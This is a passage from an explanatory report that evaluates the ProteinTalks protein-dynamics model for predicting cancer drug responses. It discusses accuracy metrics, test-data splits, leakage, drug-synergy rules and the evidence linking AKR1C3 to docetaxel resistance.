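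Other teams build known biology into the network. Antonopoulos, Nordenstorm and Nilsson (2026), in *Zero-shot prediction of drug responses using biologically informed neural networks*, did this for the chemical switching of proteins over time, which ProteinTalks doesn't measure. They also used their model to predict responses to drugs it hadn't been trained on. This approach seems promising to the extent that the known biology is right for the cells being studied, but cancer cells often deviate from normal biology.

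### How can a model accept a drug it has never seen?

The rule f needs more information about a drug than its name. The compositional perturbation autoencoder learns a separate set of numbers for each drug in its training data, so it can predict the effects of new combinations of those drugs and doses. But it has no numbers to use for an unseen drug unless researchers also supply information about the molecule.

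One option is to give the model the drug's chemical structure. Software can convert a molecule into a list of numbers, for example by recording which small chemical fragments it contains. In *Learning chemical sensitivity reveals mechanisms of cellular response*, Connell, Garcia and colleagues combined structures with RNA measurements to predict how sensitive cells are to hundreds of compounds. (Hani Goodarzi, a co-author, praised the ProteinTalks dataset.) *Towards Generalizable Data-Driven Pharmacokinetics with Interpretable Neural ODEs* (2025) describes a neural ODE that uses structures to forecast a drug's concentration in the body over time.

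Every drug has a structure, so this method works even for compounds whose action is unknown. But similar molecules can behave very differently, and 63 drugs are a small sample for learning how structure relates to behavior. The method also suits small molecules best. For an antibody-drug conjugate, a list of fragments from the cell-killing chemical would not show where the antibody delivers it.

Another option is to describe a drug by the proteins it acts on. This fits the melanoma equation, where a researcher can simulate a new drug by perturbing its target. Two drugs with the same target then have similar descriptions even if their structures are unrelated, so the model doesn't have to learn that similarity from data. However, the descriptions may be too similar, because many drugs also act on proteins beyond their official targets, and records of these are incomplete. Some targets may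 also be missing from the 5,585 measured protein groups, in which case the model would have to learn their effects from other proteins.

Researchers could also treat some cells with the new drug, measure the proteins after 6 hours, and use the model to predict the rest of the response. The early response includes effects that neither the drug's structure nor its list of known targets would reveal, and it is measured in the cells of interest. But each new drug would then need a laboratory experiment, whereas a structure or target list allows a prediction from existing records.

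The news reports don't specify which kind of description ProteinTalks uses for the 81 unseen drugs in its main test. This affects how impressive the reported 88% accuracy is, because forecasting survival from the cells' early response is much easier than forecasting it from a chemical formula. One indirect clue is that the team also ranked about 3,000 drugs for individual patients. Measuring even one early proteome per drug would have taken about 3,000 samples, nearly half the estimated size of the training set, so the model probably relied on structures or known targets for that task.

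### Does the model cover interactions between proteins?

Accounts of how ProteinTalks uses protein interactions seem to conflict, but they are compatible because "interaction" can mean two different things. According to NEWSru.co.il, the model follows changes in many proteins and the interactions between them, and Sun and colleagues write that it "encodes protein networks". La Nueva España describes the training data as protein amounts at four times, which don't directly show which proteins bind to each other.

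Laboratory biologists say two proteins interact if they physically bind. They often detect this by pulling one protein out of broken-up cells and identifying whatever is attached to it. None of the accounts of ProteinTalks mentions such measurements.

To a modeller, two proteins interact if the level of one affects the predicted rate of change of the other. Proteins A and B in the worked example interact in this sense, but they need not touch. B might act on A through a chain of five other proteins, or it might have no effect on A at all if a third protein that the model leaves out affects both. Conversely, two proteins can be constantly bound together, but if their amounts never change, no dependence between them will show up in a model. Molinelli and colleagues accordingly describe their weights as representing "direct or indirect interactions".

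Protein amounts can still hint at binding, since proteins that work in the same complex tend to rise and fall together. The HeLa study in *Beyond abundance* used interaction data derived from such correlations, but combined it with RNA data and measurements of chemical switching to estimate what the proteins were doing. At the 2025 Westlake symposium, Guo listed prior knowledge, static architecture and dynamic states as separate kinds of data that a virtual cell needs. The ProteinTalks measurements describe dynamic states, while physical binding presumably falls under static architecture.

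Readers should be cautious even about treating the learned dependences as cause and effect. In *Network inference from perturbation time course data*, Sarmah, Smith and colleagues (2022) define a connection as the effect of one item on another's rate of change, "though not necessarily in a physical sense". They point out that such connections approach true causes only if the model includes every component of the system, which is rarely possible. Their method also needs a separate experiment to disturb each item. For ProteinTalks this would mean 5,585 targeted interventions, but the team used 63 drugs, many of which probably disturb several proteins at once.

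Sarmah and colleagues tested their method on simulated networks whose connections they already knew. With three time points and heavy noise, it classified over 85% of the connections correctly in networks of two items and over 70% in networks of three. That is surprisingly accurate for such poor data, but accuracy fell when the network grew by just one item, and a proteome contains thousands of proteins.

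This may not matter much for predicting survival. If B reliably rises before A recovers, B is a useful warning sign whatever the reason. But it matters a great deal for choosing a new drug target, because if a third protein drives both, blocking B won't affect A.

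## How well does it predict drugs it has not seen?

ProteinTalks was 88% accurate at predicting how cancer cells would respond to 81 drugs outside its training data, according to Abel. This is probably the model's most important laboratory test, because researchers mainly need predictions for drugs they haven't tried on a cell line. The test was also fairly ambitious, since the model was trained on only 63 drugs.

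La Nueva España also reports that ProteinTalks did better than several methods based on gene activity or conventional machine learning. It doesn't give their scores, so it's unclear how much of an improvement 88% is. It describes the 81 drugs as anticancer compounds, so the test covered new drugs of a familiar kind rather than arbitrary chemicals.

### Cell survival or protein changes?

News reports describe the model's output differently. Abel writes that it predicted the cells' response. La Nueva España also uses "response" for the 81 compounds, but introduces ProteinTalks as a model that recreates how a cancer cell's proteins change after treatment. NEWSru.co.il describes the tests as forecasting how effective drugs would be.

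"Response" could therefore mean that the cells died or that their proteins changed. Cell death seems much more likely, because a percentage accuracy suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether a drug works on a cell line. Protein amounts vary continuously, so researchers usually score predictions of them by correlation or average error. If the 88% did refer to proteins, it would be less impressive, because predicting "no change" for every protein could also score well if most of them barely changed.

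### What 88% accuracy can mean

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. It is hard to interpret without knowing how often the drugs worked, and neither Abel nor La Nueva España gives that number.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 combinations of a drug and a cell line, and the cells respond in 150 of them. Always predicting "no response" would be 85% accurate but would never find a useful drug. This is a baseline, a simple prediction method that a more complex model must beat to be worth using. A model with 88% accuracy might find 90 of the 150 responses and raise 60 false alarms. It would miss 40% of the responses, and 40% of the responses it predicted would be wrong.

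Now suppose 500 of the pairs respond. Always answering "no response" would be only 50% accurate, and a model with 88% accuracy could find 440 of the 500 responding pairs, again with 60 false alarms.

Models with the same accuracy can also make very different errors on the same data. With 150 responding pairs, one model could reach 88% accuracy by finding only 30 of them with no false positives, and another by finding all 150 with 120 false positives.

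| Model | Responding pairs (of 1,000) | Found | False alarms | Accuracy | Share of recommendations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no response" | 150 | 0 | 0 | 85% | (makes none) |
| Cautious | 150 | 30 | 0 | 88% | 100% |
| Intermediate | 150 | 90 | 60 | 88% | 60% |
| Eager | 150 | 150 | 120 | 88% | 56% |
| Same accuracy, more responders | 500 | 440 | 60 | 88% | 88% |

The share of responders depends partly on how researchers define a response. Drugs kill different proportions of cells, so researchers have to choose a cut-off, such as a certain dose killing at least half the cells. A stricter cut-off leaves fewer responders, so always answering "no response" scores higher.

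The missing counts are easy to report. Ralls's *Digital twins of cancer patients could help doctors find better treatments* describes a model from University College London that correctly predicted treatment outcomes for 23 of 31 TNBC patients, or 74%. Treatment eliminated the cancer in 14 patients, and the model got 10 of those right, along with 13 of the other 17. Always predicting that some cancer would remain would have scored 55%, so the model beat that baseline by 19 percentage points. Without the counts for ProteinTalks, we can't tell whether it beat the equivalent baseline by 3 points or by 38. The two models had very different tasks, so their raw percentages don't indicate which is better.

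The share of responders can also change between the test and actual use. The ProteinTalks team later searched about 3,000 drugs for individual patients, and most of those drugs probably won't help a given patient. Suppose 150 of them would work, and the model finds 88% of those while wrongly recommending 12% of the rest, as in the last row of the table. It would recommend 132 drugs that work and 342 that don't, so only 28% of its recommendations would be right. This could still save researchers a lot of work, because they would test 474 drugs instead of 3,000 and miss only 18 that work. But the model's accuracy would still be 88%, lower than the 95% they would get by rejecting every drug.

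### Strong drugs, sensitive cells and chance

A model can score well by identifying which drugs are powerful in general, even if it can't predict which cells a particular drug will work on. Suppose the team tested all 81 drugs on all 18 cell lines, and 20 of the drugs killed 17 lines each while the other 61 killed only one each. A model that labelled each drug "strong" or "weak" and ignored the cells would be right 94% of the time.

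Such a model could help a company discard weak compounds, but it couldn't help a doctor choose between two strong drugs for a patient. Researchers can check for this by scoring the predictions for each drug separately, to see whether the model identifies the cell lines that respond to that drug.

Chance also matters with only 81 drugs. If the team made one yes-or-no prediction per drug, 88% means 71 of 81 were right, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 93%. If the team tested each drug on several cell lines, the interval would be narrower, but by less than the number of extra results suggests, because predictions for the same drug tend to be right or wrong together.

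### Four ways to hold out test data

Researchers test a model on data that they held out of its training. There are four main ways to choose these data, and each answers a different question. Take the 63 training drugs and 18 cell lines as an example, and suppose there is a survival result for every drug on every line, or 1,134 pairs. Holding out roughly a fifth of the drugs, lines or pairs would look like this:

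| Held-out data | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 227 pairs scattered across the grid | What are the missing results for familiar drugs and cells? |
| New drugs | All 18 results for each of 13 drugs | Will a new drug work on familiar cells? |
| New cell lines | All 63 results for each of 4 lines | Will a familiar drug work for a new patient? |
| Both new | The 52 pairs that combine those 13 drugs with those 4 lines | Will a new drug work for a new patient? |

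Randomly chosen pairs of drug and cell line are usually the easiest to predict. About 14 of each drug's 18 results remain in the training data, and if the drug killed 13 of those 14 lines, it will probably kill the others too. *Virtual cells* notes that random splits can preserve information about the cell line, drug or batch, so they don't show that a model works on unfamiliar biology. Splitting individual protein samples at random would be an even weaker test, because the model could train on a treatment's effects at 6 and 48 hours and then be tested on the same treatment at 24 hours.

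The 81 drugs in the test were new to the model, but neither Abel nor La Nueva España says whether the cell lines were also new. If the team used the same 18 lines, the model had already learned how each one reacts to dozens of other drugs, which makes its response to a new drug considerably easier to predict. The result would then be directly relevant to a company that wants to try a new compound on a standard set of cell lines.

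A test in which only the drug is new would be less relevant to a doctor. A patient's tumour is like a new cell line but differs even more from those the model was trained on, because it has its own mutations and has never grown in a dish. If the doctor is choosing between established drugs, the closest test is the one with new cell lines. If the choice includes drugs the model wasn't trained on, both the tumour and the drug are new, which is generally the hardest case.

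Testing both at once also leaves a lot of data unused. In the example, the model could train only on the 700 pairs that combine the other 50 drugs with the other 14 lines. It couldn't use the remaining 382 pairs, since each contains either a test drug or a test line. With only 18 lines, researchers would probably do better to hold out one line at a time and repeat the test 18 times.

All four designs can still use data from only one laboratory. Hu and Chen (2025) found in *Insights into Artificial Intelligence Virtual Cells* that most evaluations of virtual cells do this, and that models often transfer poorly between laboratories and measurement platforms. They also criticize researchers for not yet handling differences in dose, timing and drug combinations systematically. A model could pass a new-drug test at one dose but fail when another laboratory uses half that dose.

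### How similar drugs leak information

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers gets into the training data. It is hard to avoid with drugs because so many of them are similar. Paclitaxel and docetaxel, for instance, are chemically similar chemotherapies that stop cells from dividing in the same way. If a model trains on paclitaxel, docetaxel is technically an unseen drug, but the model could probably predict its effects well by copying the paclitaxel results.

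The 63 training drugs are all approved cancer treatments, and the 81 test drugs are all anticancer compounds, so the two sets probably share several drug families. This overlap could have a large effect on the score. Suppose 60 of the 81 test drugs have a close relative in the training data, and the model is right about 57 of those (95%) but only 14 of the other 21 (67%). The total would be 71 out of 81, which again rounds to 88%.

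Predictions for drugs similar to known ones are still useful, since many new cancer drugs are variations on old ones. But we can learn little from them about how well the model would predict the effects of drugs that work in new ways, for which researchers have the least other evidence.

One remedy is to hold out whole drug families. A test on docetaxel, for example, would require removing paclitaxel from the training data too. Another is to compare the model with a baseline that finds the most similar training drug and copies its results. Similarity could be measured by chemical structure or shared protein targets, and researchers should try both. If ProteinTalks clearly beats this baseline, it has learned more than which drugs are similar.

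Drugs can also enter the training data as part of a combination. ProteinTalks was trained on 59 drug pairs, so a test on unseen drugs has to exclude every drug in those pairs, even if it was never used alone in training. Test data can also influence a model indirectly. If researchers repeatedly check the test score and adjust the model, they will tend to end up with a version that happens to suit the test drugs.

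### Do complex models beat simple baselines?

In 2025 there was good reason to doubt that a model like ProteinTalks could predict the effects of drugs it had not seen. In a *Nature Methods* comparison, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested how well seven deep-learning models, five of them foundation models, predict changes in a cell's RNA levels after researchers alter one or two genes. None beat deliberately simple baselines. For two genes, the baseline added together the effects of altering each gene alone. For a gene the model had not seen, the baselines included a simple linear model and the average effect seen in training.

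Predicting the average works well in such tests because different interventions often have similar effects. Many of them slow a cell's growth, and the same groups of genes change activity when that happens. A model that always predicts this common reaction can have a fairly low average error without using any information about the intervention.

In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested over 600 models to try to resolve the dispute. They work at GenBio AI, which Eric Xing co-founded, and some of the models they tested are the company's own, so they have an interest in the answer. However, their results are mixed enough to inform both sides.

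The researchers saw little benefit from foundation models on a popular older dataset, in line with the sceptics, but more on a larger one with about 2,000 gene alterations in each of four cell lines. To predict the effect of altering a gene in the larger dataset, they took a description of the gene from a foundation model, found the training genes with the most similar descriptions, and averaged the effects of altering those. In one leukaemia line, the best descriptions closed 77% of the gap between the accuracy of always predicting the average effect and the estimated limit set by experimental error.

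The source of the description mattered most. The ten best descriptions all drew on existing biological knowledge, such as networks of known protein interactions or written summaries of what genes do. Descriptions from models of DNA sequences or protein structures were generally much weaker, and some did no better than the baselines. Cole and colleagues also tried several more elaborate ways of turning a description into a prediction, including diffusion models, but none beat the simple averaging method with the best description.

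### What happened with unseen drugs

The results for unseen drugs were weaker. Cole and colleagues used Tahoe-100M, a collection of RNA measurements that, according to Hu and Chen, covers about 1,200 small molecules and 50 cell lines. When they tried to predict how much each gene's activity would change, none of the drug descriptions they tested convincingly beat the baselines. They got a similar result on a second drug dataset.

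When the task was only to predict which genes would change significantly, some of the Tahoe-100M predictions clearly beat the baselines. Describing drugs by their protein targets worked best, followed closely by a traditional method that lists the chemical fragments in each molecule. Most of the newer foundation models of chemical structure did worse than the fragment lists, perhaps because they were designed for chemistry and not for biology.

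The same data can support opposite conclusions depending on the score used, which is a good reason not to rely on a single accuracy figure for ProteinTalks. A model could be good at sorting drugs into "works" and "doesn't work" but poor at predicting how many cells survive, or the reverse.

Cole and colleagues also tested predictions for familiar interventions in new cell lines, using an RNA model called State as the comparison. Their fairly simple neural network roughly matched or beat State in three of six comparisons, with an improvement of up to 64%. When they replaced its description of each intervention with only a label, the results barely changed in most cases. A model doesn't need a description of a drug if its training data already include the drug's effects. Tests on new drugs and tests on new cell lines can therefore measure quite different abilities, and success in one doesn't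 guarantee success in the other.

The later evidence qualifies the 2025 result more than it overturns it. *Virtual cells* concludes that the failures don't invalidate foundation models, but that the models' advantages depend on the data split, the baselines, the score and how researchers process the data. They also depend on the task. If the effects of two interventions simply add up, a complex model can't improve on adding them. The review also cites work that found no general rule that more training data improves performance.

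### How much of this applies to ProteinTalks?

The finding that complex models often predict less accurately than simple ones comes from RNA data, mostly from experiments that altered genes rather than testing drugs. ProteinTalks differs in ways that could make it more accurate. Many of the RNA datasets measure individual cells, which gives very noisy readings, while each ProteinTalks sample averages over many cells. The model also uses measurements taken at several times. And if its main output is cell survival, it doesn't have to predict thousands of gene changes correctly.

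However, ProteinTalks has far fewer examples of drugs and cells to learn from. Cole and colleagues found that even their larger datasets were small enough for foundation models to overfit, learning patterns in the training data that didn't hold elsewhere. In their tests, adjusting a pretrained model to the task improved predictions with one method and worsened them with others. A dataset of 63 drugs and 18 cell lines puts any large neural network at serious risk of overfitting.

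The need for strong baselines applies regardless of the type of data. In the 81-drug test, the useful ones would be quick to run:

- always giving the more common answer;
- predicting from how sensitive each cell line is in general, so that a line that responded to 40 of the 63 training drugs gets a "yes" for every new drug, and one that responded to 5 gets a "no";
- copying the result for the most similar training drug;
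- fitting a linear model to the proteins in untreated cells, together with a description of the drug.

The "conventional machine learning" that La Nueva España mentions may include something like the last of these. The newspaper doesn't mention the others, which are the ones that would detect an uneven share of responders, a few generally fragile cell lines, or leakage between similar drugs.

Unlike the gene-activity methods it is compared with, ProteinTalks measures proteins, follows cells after treatment and uses a neural ODE, and any of these differences could explain a better score. A 2023 study by Sun and colleagues found that adding protein data improved predictions of drug sensitivity, so the proteins may well account for part of the gain. To find out how much, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by training the same neural ODE on RNA from the same treated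 cells.

A fair comparison would also train every method on the same drugs and cell lines. A gene-activity model trained on other cancers and doses would be at a disadvantage unrelated to its use of RNA data.

### Melanoma, colorectal, lung and pancreatic cancer

The ProteinTalks team also extended the model to melanoma, colorectal, lung and pancreatic cancer cells. Because the extension used new protein data from those cancers, it is evidence that the method works beyond breast cancer, but not that a model trained only on breast cancer cells can predict how a lung cancer cell will respond.

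There are good biological reasons to expect the model to need new data. Paclitaxel attacks machinery that all dividing cells share, so what the model learned about it in breast cancer could apply fairly well to other cancers. Other drugs depend on features that are common in one cancer and rare in another. About half of melanomas have a mutation in the gene *BRAF* that drives their growth, and drugs that block the BRAF protein can be very effective against them. Such mutations are rare in breast cancer, so the model would have had little chance to learn from the original 18 cell lines how blocking BRAF affects a cell that relies on it.

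Adapting a model to a new cancer can still be useful if it takes much less data than training one from scratch. This can be tested by comparing the adapted model with an identical one trained only on the new cancer. If the adapted model predicts drug response in lung cancer as well after training on three cell lines as the other does after ten, then it learned something general from the breast cancer data about how cells react to drugs. If both need ten, the team has shown that its method can be reused, but each new cancer will require another large round of experiments.

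A stricter test would use no treated cells from the new cancer. Researchers could give the breast cancer model the proteomes of untreated lung cancer cells and compare its forecasts with survival results not used in its training. Gonçalves and colleagues' survey of 949 cell lines contains both kinds of data for many cancers. Differences in how the two laboratories measured proteins would make the comparison harder, but a model meant for hospitals will eventually have to work despite such differences.

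## Can it find useful drug pairs and explain resistance?

ProteinTalks has suggested drug pairs and a cause of resistance, but the evidence for the resistance finding is stronger. The model linked the protein AKR1C3 to docetaxel resistance, and La Nueva España reports laboratory tests of that protein. The newspaper mentions no tests of the four drug pairs for triple-negative breast cancer, so it is unclear whether they are confirmed results or predictions.

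### Why predict pairs?

A cancer cell can often escape one drug by changing its proteins, and a second drug may block the escape. OncLive's *Combination Therapy Overcomes Treatment Resistance in Breast Cancer Models* (2026) describes TargetScore, a tool that uses the responses of protein networks to choose drugs that block such escapes. For example, treated cells may increase DNA repair or evade the immune system. Targeting two pathways at once improved results in several laboratory models of advanced breast cancer. ProteinTalks should be suited to finding such drug pairs because its training data shows how proteins change after treatment.

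Laboratories can't test every drug pair. The 63 training drugs allow 1,953 pairs, and a list of 3,000 drugs allows about 4.5 million. The ProteinTalks team measured 59 pairs, about 3% of the 1,953 if they all came from the training drugs. Korkut and colleagues had an easier task in their melanoma study because their 12 drugs allow only 66 pairs. They tested combinations systematically in a single cell line, then simulated thousands of untested conditions.

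Even if the ProteinTalks team tested its 59 pairs on every cell line, the model was trained on few examples that could show what makes two drugs work well together, and on none of three drugs given at once. Treatment for early TNBC often includes four chemotherapy drugs and pembrolizumab, though not all at once. The 63 drugs can form 39,711 sets of three, and success with pairs wouldn't show that the model can predict the effects of any of these sets.

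### What counts as synergy?

Suppose drug A kills 40 out of 100 cells and drug B kills 30. If neither drug changes how the other works, the number that they kill together depends on how many cells are vulnerable to both. Each of the common rules for synergy corresponds to a different assumption about this overlap:

| Rule | Assumed overlap | Predicted deaths | Would 50% be synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|
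| Highest single agent | A would kill every cell that B kills | 40% | Yes |
| Bliss independence | B kills the same share of A's survivors as of all cells | 58% | No |
| Simple sum | No cell is vulnerable to both drugs | 70% | No |

Under Bliss independence, drug A leaves 60% of the cells alive and drug B kills 30% of those, so 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% survive and 58% die. Under the highest-single-agent rule, the expected effect of the pair is that of the better drug alone.

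An observed 50% therefore counts as synergy only under the highest-single-agent rule. Under the Bliss rule, it means the drugs interfere with each other. The highest-single-agent rule is useful for deciding whether adding B achieves anything, while Bliss is better for detecting whether the drugs strengthen each other. The simple sum is common in news reports but fails for strong drugs. If A killed 60% of the cells and B killed 70%, the pair would have to kill more than 130% to count as synergistic.

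None of these rules takes proper account of dose. Suppose one dose of a drug kills 10% of cells and a double dose kills 50%. Bliss predicts 19% for two single doses, so the drug appears to be strongly synergistic with itself. Researchers can avoid this with the combination index, which compares the doses needed for the same effect:

CI = a/A + b/B

Here a and b are the doses in the combination, and A and B are the doses each drug would need alone to produce the same effect. If the combination needs only half of A and a quarter of B, the index is 0.75. An index below 1 means synergy, and a drug combined with itself always scores 1.

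### How strong is the evidence for the four pairs?

La Nueva España describes the combined effect as greater than that of either drug alone. This matches the highest-single-agent rule, the easiest synergy rule to pass, but the newspaper doesn't name a rule, and the pairs may also have passed a stricter one. Sun and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that the model "robustly predicts drug efficacy and synergy", but they don't give a rule either. Neither source names the drugs in the four pairs.

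The number of pairs that failed is also missing. Four successes for ProteinTalks would be impressive if the team tested five pairs, but much less so if it tested fifty. By comparison, Inside Precision Medicine reports that researchers at IRB Barcelona used an older model, based on 64 known drug pairings, to propose ten new pairs for breast cancer. Seven showed strong synergy in cells, and one of those, raloxifene with cabozantinib, also worked in mice.

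Even a complete count would need a comparison with randomly chosen pairs. Two drugs rarely kill exactly the same cells, so many pairs will work at least slightly better than the better drug alone. If half of all random pairs did, four successes out of eight would be no better than chance.

Other methods have produced similar evidence without following proteins over time. Drug Target Review's *New predictive model identifies synergistic drug pairings* covers iDOMO, a tool from Mount Sinai in New York that uses gene activity. It identified trifluridine and monobenzone as a pair for TNBC, and the two together slowed cancer cell growth in the laboratory more than either did alone. The article defines synergy as an effect greater than the sum of the drugs' separate effects, but this result shows only that the pair passed the highest-single-agent rule. King's College London's *AI helps discover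 surprising drug combos for breast cancer treatment* describes how researchers used a language model to find six promising pairs and tested them all in the laboratory.

A good baseline for ProteinTalks would be the Bliss calculation, which needs only the results for single drugs. If the model can't predict the effect of a new pair more accurately than this calculation does, its protein forecasts aren't helping with combinations, even if it predicts single drugs well.

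### Known pairs are an easier test

A quick way to check a model like this is to see whether it gives higher scores to drug pairs that researchers have already validated or doctors already use. Failing this check would be worrying, but passing it is weaker evidence than predicting a new pair and then confirming it.

The model may have trained on some of the known pairs. All 63 single drugs in the ProteinTalks data were already approved, so the 59 combinations could easily include standard treatments. Doctors also tend to combine drugs that are effective alone. A model that gave high scores to individually effective drugs would therefore rank many known pairs near the top, even if it had learned nothing about how drugs interact.

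A drug pair can also help patients without being synergistic in cells. Suppose 40% of patients respond to drug A and 30% respond to drug B, independently. If all of them receive both, 58% will respond to at least one, even if neither drug strengthens the other in any tumour. This is the Bliss calculation applied to patients instead of cells. A high synergy score for such a pair would be wrong, but it would count as a success in a test based on clinical use.

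Some of the drug pairs counted as failures in the comparison may be good combinations, because nobody has properly tested most pairs that aren't in clinical use. The researchers can check a new prediction by running the experiment.

### Synergy in a dish says nothing about combined toxicity

The training experiments used only cancer cells, so they can't show what a pair of drugs does to healthy tissue. Two drugs might be equally synergistic against a tumour and against the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. Doctors would then have to lower both doses, and the advantage could disappear. One drug can also slow the liver's breakdown of another, raising the second drug's concentration in the blood to a dangerous level.

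Cellworks (2026), a company that sells treatment-prediction software, screened 544 drug pairs it expected to be effective and flagged 6.8% of them, or about 37, for a risky interaction. Nearly a fifth of the flagged pairs had already failed in clinical trials because of toxicity. The company was promoting its own tool, so these figures need independent confirmation. A pair without a flag isn't necessarily safe, and James Wingrove, the company's chief development officer, acknowledges that "the toxicity of many drug combinations is unknown".

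A useful drug pair harms the tumour much more than the patient. Researchers could start by testing the four ProteinTalks pairs on healthy cells at the same doses, but they would still need animal studies and then trials in people.

### From a flagged protein to a cause

AKR1C3 is an enzyme that converts weak sex hormones into stronger ones. The model linked it to docetaxel resistance, but a protein can help predict resistance without causing it. For example, cells under chemical stress activate a protein called NRF2, which switches on many protective genes, including the one for AKR1C3. A protein made from another of those genes could be causing the resistance, while AKR1C3 only rises alongside it.

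La Nueva España describes an experiment in which the researchers lowered AKR1C3 and the cells regained sensitivity to docetaxel. Cytotoxicity assays, which measure how many cells a treatment kills, confirmed the result. This is much stronger evidence that AKR1C3 contributes to resistance than the model's explanation alone, because lowering AKR1C3 should have made no difference if it were only correlated with resistance.

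Showing that lowering AKR1C3 restores sensitivity to docetaxel requires controls that the newspaper doesn't describe, such as lowering AKR1C3 without adding docetaxel. Suppose docetaxel kills 20% of the original cells and 52% of the cells with less AKR1C3. If lowering AKR1C3 kills 40% of cells by itself, Bliss independence, which assumes the two treatments act independently, also predicts 52%, so the cells would be no more sensitive to docetaxel than before.

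Researchers can also control for side effects of the method used to lower a protein. They often use short pieces of RNA that make the cell destroy its instructions for that protein, but these pieces can affect other genes too. Testing two different pieces that target the same gene helps rule this out, as does restoring the protein and checking that resistance returns.

Lowering a protein shows whether resistant cells need it, but researchers have to raise it in sensitive cells to find out whether it is enough to cause resistance. *Targeting AXL overcomes resistance to docetaxel therapy in advanced prostate cancer* reports both experiments for the protein AXL. Raising AXL made two prostate cancer lines more resistant to docetaxel, and lowering it made a resistant line more sensitive. Amuvatinib, a drug that inhibits AXL, gave a similar result. La Nueva España mentions only the lowering experiment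 for AKR1C3, so the published case for that protein looks less complete.

It would also help to know how many flagged proteins the ProteinTalks team tested. AKR1C3 was already well known in research on drug resistance. It may have been at the top of the model's list, or the team may have picked it from a longer list because it was familiar. If so, some of the credit belongs to the earlier research.

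### Was the AKR1C3 finding new?

The general idea wasn't new. The 2024 review *AKR1C3 in carcinomas* links the enzyme to cisplatin, 5-FU and doxorubicin resistance across several cancers. According to *The structural basis of aldo-keto reductase 1C3 inhibition* (2025), other researchers were already developing compounds to block the enzyme, mainly for use alongside existing cancer drugs.

The closest earlier result concerns paclitaxel, which works in nearly the same way as docetaxel. *Aldo-Keto Reductase 1C3 Mediates Chemotherapy Resistance in Esophageal Adenocarcinoma via ROS Detoxification* showed that oesophageal cancer cells with high levels of AKR1C3 were less likely to die when treated with paclitaxel. The enzyme also protected them from cisplatin, oxaliplatin and 5-FU. These drugs attack cells in different ways, which suggests that AKR1C3 gives general protection. One possible explanation,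 indicated in the title, is that the enzyme helps remove reactive oxygen species, damaging molecules that build up in stressed cells.

None of these works reports testing AKR1C3 with docetaxel in breast cancer, so that specific link may be new. But given the paclitaxel result, it would be a fairly modest extension of what researchers already knew.

The evidence from breast cancer is mixed, but it is strongest for tamoxifen, a hormone therapy. In *The role of AKR1 family in tamoxifen resistant invasive lobular breast cancer*, researchers found that raising AKR1C3 in sensitive cells increased the tamoxifen dose needed for the same effect, while lowering it in resistant cells reduced that dose. They saw the same pattern with two closely related enzymes, AKR1C1 and AKR1C2, so AKR1C3 may be only one of several enzymes that contribute to resistance.

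AKR1C3 could also protect cells from doxorubicin, a common chemotherapy for breast cancer. *Aldo–Keto Reductase AKR1C1–AKR1C4* describes how the enzyme converts doxorubicin into doxorubicinol, which binds less well to DNA and is far less toxic to cells. But in *Alterations in estrogen signalling pathways upon acquisition of anthracycline resistance* (2017), removing up to 80% of the AKR1C3 from resistant breast cancer cells did not significantly change their sensitivity to doxorubicin, and raising AKR1C3 in sensitive cells did little to make them resistant.

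A more recent experiment had the opposite result. In *Target-driven machine learning–enabled virtual screening (TAME-VS) enables prioritization of AKR1C3 inhibitors* (2026), researchers grew breast cancer cells that could withstand more than 1,400 times as much doxorubicin as the original line. Two compounds that block AKR1C3 had little effect on these cells alone, but adding either one to doxorubicin significantly reduced the cells' growth. This would count as synergy by either the Bliss or the highest-single-agent rule, because when one drug does almost nothing alone, both rules predict that the pair will work about as well as the other drug alone.

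Both studies could be right. The 20% of AKR1C3 left in the 2017 experiment may have been enough to protect the cells, or the newer compounds may also block other enzymes. The two groups also created their resistant cells separately, so the cells may have become resistant for different reasons. Because a protein with a plausible mechanism can still fail a causal test in a particular set of cells, other laboratories should repeat the docetaxel experiment in several TNBC lines.

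### Other causes of resistance

AKR1C3 is unlikely to explain most docetaxel resistance. In *Overexpression of microRNA-145 enhanced docetaxel sensitivity in breast cancer cells*, researchers restored sensitivity in two resistant breast cancer lines, one of them triple-negative, by lowering levels of a different protein, AKT3. *Molecular Profiling of Docetaxel-Resistant Prostate Cancer Cells Identifies Multiple Mechanisms* reports several possible causes of resistance in prostate cancer. A team at Roswell Park has linked another protein, MPP8, to chemotherapy resistance in TNBC, according to OncLive's *Roswell Park Team Finds Potential Key to Chemotherapy Resistance* (2026).

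A doctor would therefore need to know which cause is behind resistance in a particular tumour. A model that follows thousands of proteins could be very useful for this, but only if it can tell the causes apart. Researchers could test this by having ProteinTalks predict which resistant cell lines depend on AKR1C3 and which on AKT3, then lowering each protein in every line. This would be a harder test than confirming one protein, because the model would also have to predict where lowering it fails.

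The AKR1C3 result also suggests trying docetaxel with a drug that blocks the enzyme. The anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin does this, and it made resistant prostate cancer cells more sensitive to radiation, according to *The Potential Preventive and Therapeutic Roles of NSAIDs in Prostate Cancer*. A recent study of sacituzumab govitecan also used a cause of resistance to choose a drug pair. Europa Press' *Una plataforma de organoides revela una forma de superar la resistencia* reports that researchers traced resistance in TNBC to overactive PI3K-AKT signalling, then added alpelisib, an approved drug that blocks it. The combination restored lasting control of the cancer in organoids and in human tumours growing in mice.

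## Do its predictions hold for patients' tumours?

The ProteinTalks team used the model to sort 501 people with TNBC by their likely outcome, and to search about 3,000 compounds for drugs that might suit three individual patients. The model's results did not determine anyone's treatment in either test. The first test suggests that the model can recognise tumours with a good or bad outlook. The second is closer to choosing a drug for a patient, but three patients are far too few to show that the choices are good.

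### The 501 biopsies

According to Abel, the researchers measured 3,651 proteins in biopsies taken before chemotherapy, and the model accurately predicted how patients fared on the treatments they received. La Nueva España lists the predicted outcomes as response to treatment, risk of relapse and survival. Neither gives a figure for the accuracy, so it is unclear whether the model predicted outcomes better than doctors already can from a tumour's size and its spread to the lymph nodes.

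The biopsy data lacked at least a third of the 5,585 protein groups that the model was trained on. This probably reduced the model's accuracy only slightly, because many proteins carry overlapping information.

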